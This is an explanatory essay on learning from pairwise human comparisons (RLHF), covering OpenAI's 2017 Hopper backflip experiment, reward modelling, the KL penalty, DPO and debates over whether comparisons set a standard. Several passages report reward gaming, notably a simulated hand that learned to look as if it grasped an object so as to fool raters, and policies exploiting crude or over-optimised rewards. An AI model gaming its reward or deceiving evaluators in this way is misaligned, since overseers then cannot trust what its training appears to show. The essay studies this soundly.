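# Learning Good Behaviour from Pairwise Human Comparisons: the Backflip Experiment and What Comparisons Leave Unspecified

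## How a system is trained from comparisons

Preference-based training teaches a computer system a task by showing people, called raters, two of its attempts and asking which is better. Each answer is called a comparison. A program learns from many comparisons to give any attempt a numerical score, and further training pushes the system towards attempts that score highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method to teach a simulated robot a backflip that nobody had defined for it. Within five years, the AI company OpenAI was using it to make language models follow instructions.

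Researchers disagree about how much such judgements can establish. A comparison records which of two behaviours is better, but not whether either is good or acceptable at all. It is an open question whether any number of comparisons can provide a standard for deciding that. Much of the disagreement depends on details of how the training works.

### Policies, rewards and the trouble with writing a reward by hand

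A household robot cleaning a table constantly receives readings from its camera and joints, and must respond by sending commands to its motors. The rule that turns readings into commands is the robot's policy. A reward function is a separate rule that gives a numerical score to whatever the robot does. In reinforcement learning, the robot acts, the reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, define a policy more exactly as a probability for each possible action in each situation, and the aim of training as maximising the expected total reward.

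The designer of a reward function can use only what the robot's sensors register. Suppose a robot is meant to clean a table, and the designer awards a point for every crumb that disappears from the camera's view. The robot can earn every point by sweeping the crumbs onto the floor or throwing a cloth over them. The designer can add penalties for both, but each penalty addresses only a failure that somebody has already thought of. Christiano and colleagues, who give table-cleaning and egg-scrambling as examples, observe that a simple reward function often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying the person who wrote it.

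Text raises the same difficulty. Researchers have long scored machine-written summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) call ROUGE a rough proxy for quality. In their tests, human judges preferred summaries optimised for a score learned from comparisons to summaries optimised for ROUGE.

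One alternative is for a person to demonstrate the task and the system to copy them. That works badly when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's, since nobody can show it what to do. Another is for a person to score everything the robot does, but reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can watch. Learning a reward function from comparisons avoids both problems, because people judge only a small sample of behaviour and the learned function scores the rest.

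### The training loop

In the 2017 experiments, the policy began untrained and acted in a simulator. The program showed a rater two clips of the policy's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds. The rater picked the better clip, marked the two as equally good, or said that they could not be compared. The program discarded pairs that could not be compared and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. A winning clip could still be poor, because the rater judged it only against the other clip.

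A neural network, the reward model, then learned to predict the raters' choices. Reinforcement learning trained the policy to raise the reward model's output, as it would have done with a hand-written reward. As the policy changed, it produced new behaviour. The program drew new clips from this behaviour for the raters to compare, then refitted the reward model using their answers. In practice the three processes ran at the same time. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, so a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time, and raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

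It matters that comparisons are collected repeatedly during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. They also tried to make better use of the raters' time by fitting several reward models to different samples of the data and asking about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

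Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, even though a mark out of ten would carry more information. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had the same difficulty with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and their tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

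### From choices to scores

To get from choices to numbers, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two behaviours, and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. For a video clip, the score is the sum of the rewards at each moment. If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it gives 1 divided by 1 + exp(−1), or about 1/1.37, which is 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%, so each extra point adds less. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting how often one player beats another from the difference between their ratings. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, it doesn't determine where zero lies on the scale.

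The reward model is fitted by choosing scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the option the rater chose. If the reward model scores A higher than B by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. A confident wrong prediction produces a much larger loss than a hesitant wrong one. When the rater declares a tie, the loss is smallest if the two scores are equal.

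If raters chose A over B in 73 of 100 trials, the loss for that pair would be lowest when their scores differ by about 1. Yes-or-no answers can therefore yield distances as well as an order. But raters seldom judge the same pair that often. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to several raters, so most of the information about distance had to come from the network generalising across similar cases.

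The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two clips grows, but tired raters make mistakes even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so even a far better clip is expected to win at most 95% of its comparisons.

### Language models and the drift penalty

The loop carries over to language models with little change. The situation is now a prompt, the action is a response, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four continuations of a passage of fiction and asked them to choose the best. They used 5,000 of these choices to train a model, and raters found its continuations more vividly descriptive than the original model's 86% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues applied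 the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using more than 64,000 pairwise comparisons.

Later developers copied the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and first trained the language model to imitate example answers they had written, using about 13,000 prompts. To train the reward model, the team used 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so ranking produced many comparisons for little extra effort. However, the pairs overlapped so heavily that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores for the language model's answers to 31,000 further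 prompts. Raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of its untuned predecessor, GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

All three projects added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In place of the bare score r, training raises

r(response) − β × log(new probability / starting probability)

where the two probabilities are those that the trained model and the starting model give to the response, and β is a number the developer picks. If training has made a response twice as likely as it was, the penalty is about 0.69β. Averaged over the trained model's own responses, the log ratio is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and papers often call this term the KL penalty.

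Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the model from settling on a single way of answering, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, the penalty also helped define the task. Their raters judged only style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic by keeping the model close to the starting model, which was already fluent.

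With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has a simple form. The probability it gives to a response is proportional to

starting probability × exp(r / β)

This training therefore reweights the responses the starting model could already produce. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its score. The smaller β is, the stronger the reweighting. Suppose two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1. With β at 1, the optimum makes the higher-scoring one e times as likely as the other, a split of about 73% to 27%. With β at 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of news articles, the ratio is exp(10), about 22,000 to 1. Actual training may stop short of this optimum. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues found a considerable gap after two million sampled continuations, and longer training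 closed most of it.

The optimum links each score to a policy, so *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the equation to express the score in terms of the policy. A response's score equals β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the language model until these ratios predict the raters' choices, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

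The format of the data has changed less than the algorithms. Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF describes current practice in *Preference Data*, a chapter updated in 2026. Raters often mark how much better one response is on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a winner and a loser before they train the reward model. Some tasks need no rater, because a program can pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. Lambert adds that nobody outside the companies knows what share of the judgements behind the latest models comes from people rather than from other AI systems.

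### Where paired comparison comes from

Psychologists were turning comparisons into scales long before anyone used them to train robots. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone proposed a law for judgements of physical intensity, which he argued applied equally to the excellence of specimens in an educational scale and to opinions on disputed public issues. He supposed that the impression a specimen makes varies from one time to the next, following a bell curve around an average. The more the curves of two specimens overlap, the more often judges put them in the wrong order. Thurstone later conceded, in *The Measurement of Value*, that the resulting unit of measurement is "frankly subjective", but added that the law allows formal checks of internal consistency. The Bradley-Terry formula also allows such checks. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then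 A should beat C 88% of the time, which anyone can test by collecting comparisons of A and C.

The scatter can differ from one specimen to another, so judges can notice gaps of different sizes equally often. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, judges notice two gaps in perceived excellence 71% of the time, though one gap is 50% wider than the other. The model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 has no separate scatter for each item, so 71% always means the same gap. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used this model in 1929 to rank chess players. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce generalized it so that the chance of choosing an option from a set of any size is proportional to that option's weight. Ziegler and colleagues used this form for their four-way choices.

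Between 2011 and 2014, several groups brought such judgements into reinforcement learning. Aaron Wilson and co-workers asked for preferences between short stretches of behaviour, though a simulated rater supplied the answers in their experiments. Riad Akrour and co-workers took the same basic approach as the 2017 paper, learning a reward function from preferences and then optimising it, but they worked on small problems and used hand-coded features of the behaviour. They also had people judge whole runs. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human time.

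## The backflip experiment

Hopper, the robot that learned to do backflips, exists only in a physics simulator. It is a flat figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, connected by three hinges. At each moment its policy receives 11 numbers, including the height of the torso, the angles of the joints and the speed at which each part is turning, and outputs the torque, or turning force, for each hinge. Researchers usually train Hopper to hop forwards, and the simulator comes with a reward function for that but not for backflips.

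Christiano and colleagues taught the backflip with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. They hired contractors for most of their experiments, but for this one they judged the clips themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, reports that the policy practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, which took much less real time to run. By the end, Hopper could flip backwards, land upright and do it again.

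In the robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random, which is unlikely to produce anything like a backflip. The rater had to pick whichever movement looked more like the start of one, which required already knowing what a backflip is.

The same settings produced two other behaviours that had no reward function. A running robot called Half-Cheetah learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In the driving game Enduro, where players normally score by overtaking, the policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars for much of the game, though changes in the background confused it.

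### The reward OpenAI wrote by hand

Christiano and colleagues write that it is unclear how anyone could design a reward function by hand for these behaviours. OpenAI's post calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Yet a footnote to the same post gives a formula for it, which took two hours to write:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

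The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, which documents the current version of the robot, explains the sensor readings behind each term. Backward spin is how fast the torso is rotating, in radians per second, with backward rotation counted as positive. Height is the torso's height in metres, about 1.25 when Hopper is standing. Joint power is the torque at each hinge multiplied by the speed at which that hinge is turning, added up over the three hinges. The total is large when the motors push hard in the direction the joints are already moving, as they do in a jump. Backward speed is how fast the torso is travelling backwards.

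The formula multiplies the other terms by the rate of spin, so a robot that jumps high without rotating earns no reward. If the torso spins backwards at 5 radians per second at a height of 1.25 metres, and the last two terms are zero, the reward is 5 × 1.375, or about 6.9. At a height of 0.2 metres, the same spin gives 5 × 1.06, or 5.3. If a robot could roll backwards along the floor at that speed, it would earn about 77% as much as one spinning at standing height. The formula doesn't require Hopper to leave the ground, complete a turn or land on its foot.

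The policy trained on the formula still produced backflips. OpenAI describes them as "a lot less elegant" than the ones learned from comparisons, and the post shows animations of both. That judgement was made by eye, and two of the three people who signed the post had also co-written the paper. OpenAI reports no measurement of elegance and no vote by outsiders. It also compared the comparison-trained policy with only one formula, which had taken two hours to write. The footnote is reasonable evidence that comparisons were quicker and gave a motion its makers preferred, but it also shows that a backflip could be learned from a formula.

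### Tests with a hidden score

For other tasks, Christiano and colleagues had a better way to check the result. They chose tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the learner, trained the policy from comparisons, and then scored the policy with the hidden function. This works if raters prefer whichever clip has the higher total reward under that function. Without such a function, the researchers could only state a goal in ordinary language, ask a person how well the behaviour met it, and publish videos. They point out that these are the cases where the method would be useful in practice. The backflip is one of them, and they give no success rate for it and no comparison with other methods.

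The tests with a hidden true reward covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. For each task or game, the researchers trained one policy on human choices and others on synthetic labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. They also trained policies directly on the true reward.

On the robot tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This is possible because a correct reward function can still be hard to learn from. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success, which made success easier to find. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. The human results are less reliable because each comes from a single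 training run, while the other curves average five. An author also supplied the feedback on two of the eight tasks because time was short.

The games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the policies matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, but they never caught up on SpaceInvaders and Breakout. The researchers also collected 5,500 human comparisons for each game, which often did only about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. They suspected that the shortfall came from labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and the contractors' uneven pace. On Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, human labels worked better than the true reward. A learner pressing buttons at random seldom overtakes anyone, so it earns little reward to learn from,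 but raters gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe the Enduro result as superhuman and concede that on Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all".

A viewer could have seen from a video that the Qbert player was stuck. The hidden score was needed to establish that a policy was achieving 80% of what was possible, or that one method required twice as many labels as another, because these would be much harder to see.

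### What the researchers told the raters

The hidden score could check the method only if contractors wanted roughly what it measured. To ensure this, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to "select the one in which better things happen" and gave them a guide to good and bad behaviour for each task.

For Hopper's ordinary task, contractors were to look first at whether the centre of the robot moved right, and to treat moving left as worse than staying still. If two clips were about equal, they were to prefer the one in which the centre was higher. In Reacher, where a robot arm has to bring a green dot close to a red one, they were to treat being near for a while and then far as worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. In BeamRider, they were to consider shooting enemy ships "good" and getting shot "very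 bad". A clip that began after the player had died counted as average play, while one that showed the death was "definitely bad".

These instructions closely followed the hidden scores. Hopper's standard reward, for example, is mainly forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright, and "move right, then stay high" is a fair summary of it. The tests therefore show that people given a standard can pass it on to a machine through a few hundred comparisons. The standard came from the instructions, and originally from whoever wrote the reward function.

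The clearest case is Ant, a walking robot. Contractors had to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and to consider speed only when it was upright in both clips or in neither. Policies trained on their choices did significantly better than those trained on synthetic labels, even when measured by the hidden reward. The researchers attribute the improvement to this one-sentence instruction. The hidden reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

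The paper contains no instructions for rating the backflip, because the researchers rated the clips themselves. They relied on their own understanding of the word "backflip", which evidently included landing upright. For keeping level with other cars in Enduro, they wrote a guide telling raters that both overtaking and being overtaken were bad, and that having no other cars around was "OK too". With that last phrase they called a kind of driving acceptable, which goes beyond ranking two clips.

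Christiano and colleagues also changed the tasks. The standard robot rewards subtract a penalty for large torques, but they removed it from the hidden score because raters cannot see torque in a video. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real robot that strains its motors uses more power and wears out sooner, even if its movements look perfect. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, where they trained drones to fly loops. They note that a person watching can judge the shape of the path but not the energy used, and that the judgement depends on the camera angle. The camera angle had already caused trouble for OpenAI in 2017, when a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping an object.

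In the standard version of Hopper, an attempt ends when the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) or drops below 0.7 metres. This rule would have ended every backflip almost as soon as it began. It also gives away part of the goal, because attempts stop whenever the learner falls. Christiano and colleagues also removed these endings and instead added a penalty to the hidden reward, which the learner had to discover from the comparisons. In the games, they didn't tell the learner when it lost a life, and they blacked out the score so that it couldn't read the reward from the screen.

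These precautions make the evidence stronger because they left the comparisons as the learner's only source of information about the goal, and it still learned most of the tasks. The raters, however, knew the goal from the beginning.

### Measuring a flip

Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, trained Hopper to backflip in three ways. One policy learned from a hand-written reward that they credit to Christiano and colleagues, presumably the formula in OpenAI's footnote. Another learned from comparisons, with the goal of doing as many backflips as possible in eight seconds. The third used their own method, in which a person watched a short piece of a backflip video beside a clip of the robot and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. They scored all three policies with the hand-written reward and counted the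 backflips by hand.

| Training method | Human judgements | Score on the hand-written reward | Backflips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | none | 19,860 | 2 |
| Comparisons | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |
| One video and similarity ratings | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |

This is weak evidence against comparisons, because Gandhi and colleagues were testing a rival method, they used 350 comparisons where the original experiment used 900, and the counts differ by only one backflip. The table is more useful as evidence about measurement. The policy trained on the hand-written reward scored almost six times as high as the one trained from a video, yet both did two backflips. If the reward was OpenAI's formula, the extra points could have come from spinning faster or higher. The backflip count doesn't measure speed or height, but it also doesn't measure whether the robot landed well.

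Later work has made flips easier to specify. In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a one-legged robot weighing 12 kilograms and tried three rewards for a front flip. They first rewarded the rotation speed of the thigh, the robot's main body, which corresponds to the torso in OpenAI's formula. The robot snapped its knee back and forth, reached 8.7 radians per second and never left the ground. A reward for angular momentum got it into the air, but it did not turn far enough. When they rewarded the rotation speed of the whole body about its centre of mass, it completed the flip, first in simulation and then on the real machine. The researchers could read the robot's height and angle from a graph, so they did not consider elegance when deciding which reward worked.

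Kim, Kwon and colleagues wrote a fuller specification for a four-legged robot's backflip in *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots* (2024). They divided the backflip into standing, sitting, jumping, flying and landing, and gave each stage its own rewards. For example, the robot earned reward for backward rotation and height in the air, and for staying still and upright on landing. They also set limits on joint movements and on hitting the ground with the body, and a real robot performed the backflip. A language model had already drafted a backflip reward for Hopper in *Text2Reward* (2023).

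Learning from comparisons improved too. In *PEBBLE* (2021), Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a double backflip learned from 300. It also reports that a reward model that scores each moment separately failed to teach the double flip, because it could not track how many times the robot had turned. OpenAI's formula and the reward model for the 2017 robot tasks both score this way. A rater may therefore have a clear standard, such as "two turns, not one", that such a model cannot represent.

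None of this settles how a flip should look. Merk and colleagues asked one person to judge pairs of drone flights and compared the answers with a reward that the same person had written by hand. Excluding ties, the two agreed on only 60.7% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Merk and colleagues conclude that people notice smoothness, timing and overall impression, which formulas miss. That is plausible, but agreement would also be low if the person's choices were inconsistent, and the study had no second judge. Some pairs were also likely to be close calls, because the program selected pairs on which its reward models disagreed. There was no true score, so the same person chose which version of the policy to put on the real drone.

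*ICPL* (2024) faced the same problem when it tried to make a simulated humanoid jump as a person would, because a simple measure of jumping favoured a robot that merely lifted its leg. Seventeen of 20 people preferred the robot trained with feedback to one from a version of the method that used none.

### Three meanings of "no objective standard"

The backflip experiment matters beyond robotics because the same method might be used to teach vaguer concepts. In a review, Rolph Recto quotes an exchange between the writer Brian Christian and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper. Christian says it is "not such a stretch" to imagine replacing the vague idea of a backflip with something vaguer, such as helpfulness, kindness or good behaviour, and Leike agrees that this is the whole point.

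Whether the replacement works depends on which kind of objective standard the backflip lacked. Saying a task has no objective standard can mean that no formula measures it, that the only way to check the result is to ask a judge, or that there is no fact about what counts as doing it well. A task can have any of these problems without the others. People could recognise backflips long before anyone wrote a formula for one, and a claim about the distant past can be true even if nobody can ever check it.

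The only difficulty in teaching Hopper a backflip was that nobody had a formula for one, and two hours' work largely solved that. Anyone can count Hopper's turns, or read the simulator's record of its height and angle, to check whether it flipped. There is also a fact to check, because "backflip" has a settled meaning, and a rater who called a forward roll a backflip would be wrong. The elegance of a backflip is harder to check. Nobody in these experiments had a formula for elegance either, and one person's opinion could be checked only against another's. The experiment did not resolve the old dispute in aesthetics over whether there are facts about elegance.

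There is usually no formula for scoring a language model's answer, although a program can test whether code runs or a sum is right. In a post from August 2024 that Willison (2024) reproduced, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" and asked how anyone could give "an objective reward for summarizing an article". Christian's comparison is fair in this respect, and the backflip is encouraging because it shows that people can teach a behaviour they would struggle to write down.

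We can sometimes check an answer without relying on a judge. If someone asks about the safe dose of a medicine, a pharmacist can compare the answer with a reference book, and a rater who preferred the wrong dose made a mistake. Tact is more like elegance, because the only way to test it is to ask more people. Safety is also hard to judge because a bad answer may cause harm weeks after the rater has seen it. A clip of Hopper shows nearly everything that matters about a backflip, but the text of an answer may show very little of what makes it safe.

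It is also less clear that there is always a fact about what a good answer would be. Two people might agree on exactly what will happen if a model explains how to pick a lock, including how many readers will be burglars and how many will be locked out of their own homes, and still disagree about whether it should answer. One of them may be mistaken, or there may be no fact to be mistaken about. The backflip experiment doesn't address that question, because its raters agreed from the start on what they were looking for.

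## The view that recognising good behaviour is enough

People can often tell that a piece of work is good without being able to say why. A teacher can pick the better of two essays without having a definition of a good essay. The researchers who developed preference-based training thought that the method needs only this ability from people, and that nobody has to state a standard if a judge can apply it. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, developed this aim into a research programme for getting AI systems to do what their users intend.

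### From a few judgements to a general score

The argument begins with goals that people can recognise but can neither write down nor demonstrate. A tactful refusal is a better example than Hopper's backflip, which only half fits because OpenAI did write a formula for it. Leike and colleagues assume that a machine can learn such goals from data. They reason that most people learn what others want, even though this involves many vague concepts, and that neural networks have already learned vague concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

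They also give a short proof that the right reward function exists. A system's history is everything it has observed and done so far, and H is the set of histories in which it behaves as it should. The proof defines a reward function that gives a reward every few steps if the history belongs to H, and gives none otherwise. If the system can stay inside H, a policy that maximises reward will keep it there. This holds even if nobody can describe H in words. But the proof doesn't establish that a neural network could learn the function from a realistic amount of data, or that training would find the best policy, and Leike and colleagues treat both as open problems. The function also sorts histories into acceptable and unacceptable, which is not what a rater does when comparing two clips.

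The argument also requires that judging a task be easier than doing it. A person who demonstrates a task tends to limit the system to their own level, whereas a person who judges results can reward a solution they would never have found. Leike and colleagues want to allow for solutions like a move that the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in 2016, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in its favour.

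The clearest examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do come from computer science. With known methods, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. In a later essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike adds everyday examples, such as spectators who can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in and shoppers who can compare smartphones without being able to build one. His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

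Many of these cases come with a written standard. The definition of a valid round trip fits in a sentence, and football has a rulebook and a scoreboard. Such cases are good evidence that checking can be easier than doing, but they don't show that a judge can manage without a stated rule. Two of Leike's other examples, peer review and how nice a phone is to hold, are closer to what the argument needs. But the 77% agreement between review committees is less impressive than it looks if a conference rejects most submissions, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Leike also reports that committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers that reviewers had rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight, which is harder to explain by chance.

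Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours. Without expensive laboratory equipment, shoppers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label lists, and poor ones often flood the market. Where people cannot judge a result unaided, Leike and colleagues propose first training assistants on narrower jobs. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, a person might rely on one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check the grammar.

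People judge only a sample of behaviour and the reward model scores the rest, which makes the method cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

A reward model learned from early behaviour may fail on later behaviour, so raters have to keep judging. If the system finds a way to score highly without doing the task, a rater can choose the other clip, and the next version of the reward model should score the trick lower. DeepMind (2017), which developed the method with OpenAI, calls this ability to spot and correct undesired behaviour a crucial part of any safety system. This correction works only if the rater notices the trick. When a simulated hand learned to look as if it was grasping an object without doing so, OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick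 white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth.

### Comparisons against scores

A judge could also apply an unstated standard by giving scores. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people made them more consistently than they gave scores, most clearly on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip. Their test of comparisons against scores, however, used data from a program that knew each clip's true total reward, not from people. The reward model learned from which clip had the higher total in one version, and learned to predict the totals in the other.

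On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that predicting them exactly was hard. On Atari, the two versions performed very differently, but neither was consistently better. The researchers had reduced the Atari rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, which removed the differences in size. Since the program never made a mistake, the experiment shows how well a network learns from each kind of data, but not whether people are more consistent when they compare.

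Later studies with human judges give more direct evidence on that. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgements as both comparisons and marks, and measured how closely each person's ranking matched the group's, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The figures ran from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for marks. People also used the marking scale very differently. One person's average mark was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65, and the share of marks at the top or bottom of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons avoid this problem because nobody has to decide what a 4 means. The gain in agreement is modest, but it matches experience elsewhere. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), which concerns search engines, cites seven earlier works for the claim that people agree more when they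 compare two documents.

Even so, people do not repeat their comparisons very reliably. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers from language models and judged them again three days later. They chose the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences.

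Comparing answers can also introduce errors. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that when language models act as judges, putting two answers side by side magnifies small and often unimportant differences in tone or style. Choices can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no set of scores can reproduce. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to human raters.

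### The first results with language models

Leike regards the 2020 work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues as the first convincing proof that preference-based training could teach a language model a vague goal. The researchers defined the task as writing the best possible summary, in their own judgement, in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). A good summary had to convey a Reddit post faithfully to someone who could not read it. In an earlier project, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought poor. This time the team gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement. On a set of test comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73%.

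Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons still won about 65% of the time after the team corrected for its longer summaries. Raters also scored summaries out of seven, and gave this model's summaries full marks 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written ones.

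The reward model's scores reflected more than a summary's length. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. On news articles, which were not in its training comparisons, it agreed with raters almost as often as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that a learned score can extend people's judgements to new cases. However, the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

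Stiennon and colleagues could not test whether comparisons teach more than demonstrations of equal quality, because they could not afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations. Raters had spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, while the imitation models learned from text that Reddit users had already written. The difference in data quality may explain part of the gap between those models and the ones trained on comparisons.

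Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to a wide range of instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The InstructGPT models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text, with little loss on standard language tests, though they still made simple mistakes. Leike wrote that even a result equivalent to a fivefold increase in size would have amazed him. He put the human feedback at about 50,000 comparisons. That count cannot include every pair in the rankings, because 33,000 rankings of at least four responses contain at least 198,000 pairs.

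The main results of both projects are based on how often raters preferred an output. They show that models can learn what raters recognise as good, but not whether the raters were right.

Companies still use comparisons, though outsiders can see little of how they do so. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, justifies collecting them in much the same way as Leike, saying that it is far easier for both people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He describes developers buying comparisons in weekly batches, and says a smaller contract costs about $500,000. Ideally, the answers being compared come from the model in training or a closely related one, so the feedback stays fresh, though it arrives more slowly. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect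 it, and many new teams use AI feedback instead of human raters.

### The dispute over the reward button

Around the end of 2022, researchers on AI safety forums argued about whether preference-based training helped with outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right objective for a system to pursue. Critics said that it merely replaces a formula with a person holding a reward button. Animal trainers work in the same way, and giving someone a button does not determine when they should press it. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a post that collects such objections, calls the method "not a specification, only a process".

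Defenders replied that the test should be how hard a system can optimise a reward before its behaviour goes wrong, and that rewards learned from human feedback withstand more optimisation than traditional hand-written ones. The *Compendium* also includes this argument, and credits it to a commenter named Richard.

Stiennon and colleagues' results support him, at least for summaries. They generated many summaries of each post, kept the highest-scoring one, and then increased the number to choose from. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they scored the summaries with ROUGE than when they used a reward model. As the summaries improved, ROUGE's agreement with raters fell from about 57% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the reward models still agreed with raters 62% of the time. The reward model's score also stopped tracking quality when the researchers optimised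 against it strongly enough.

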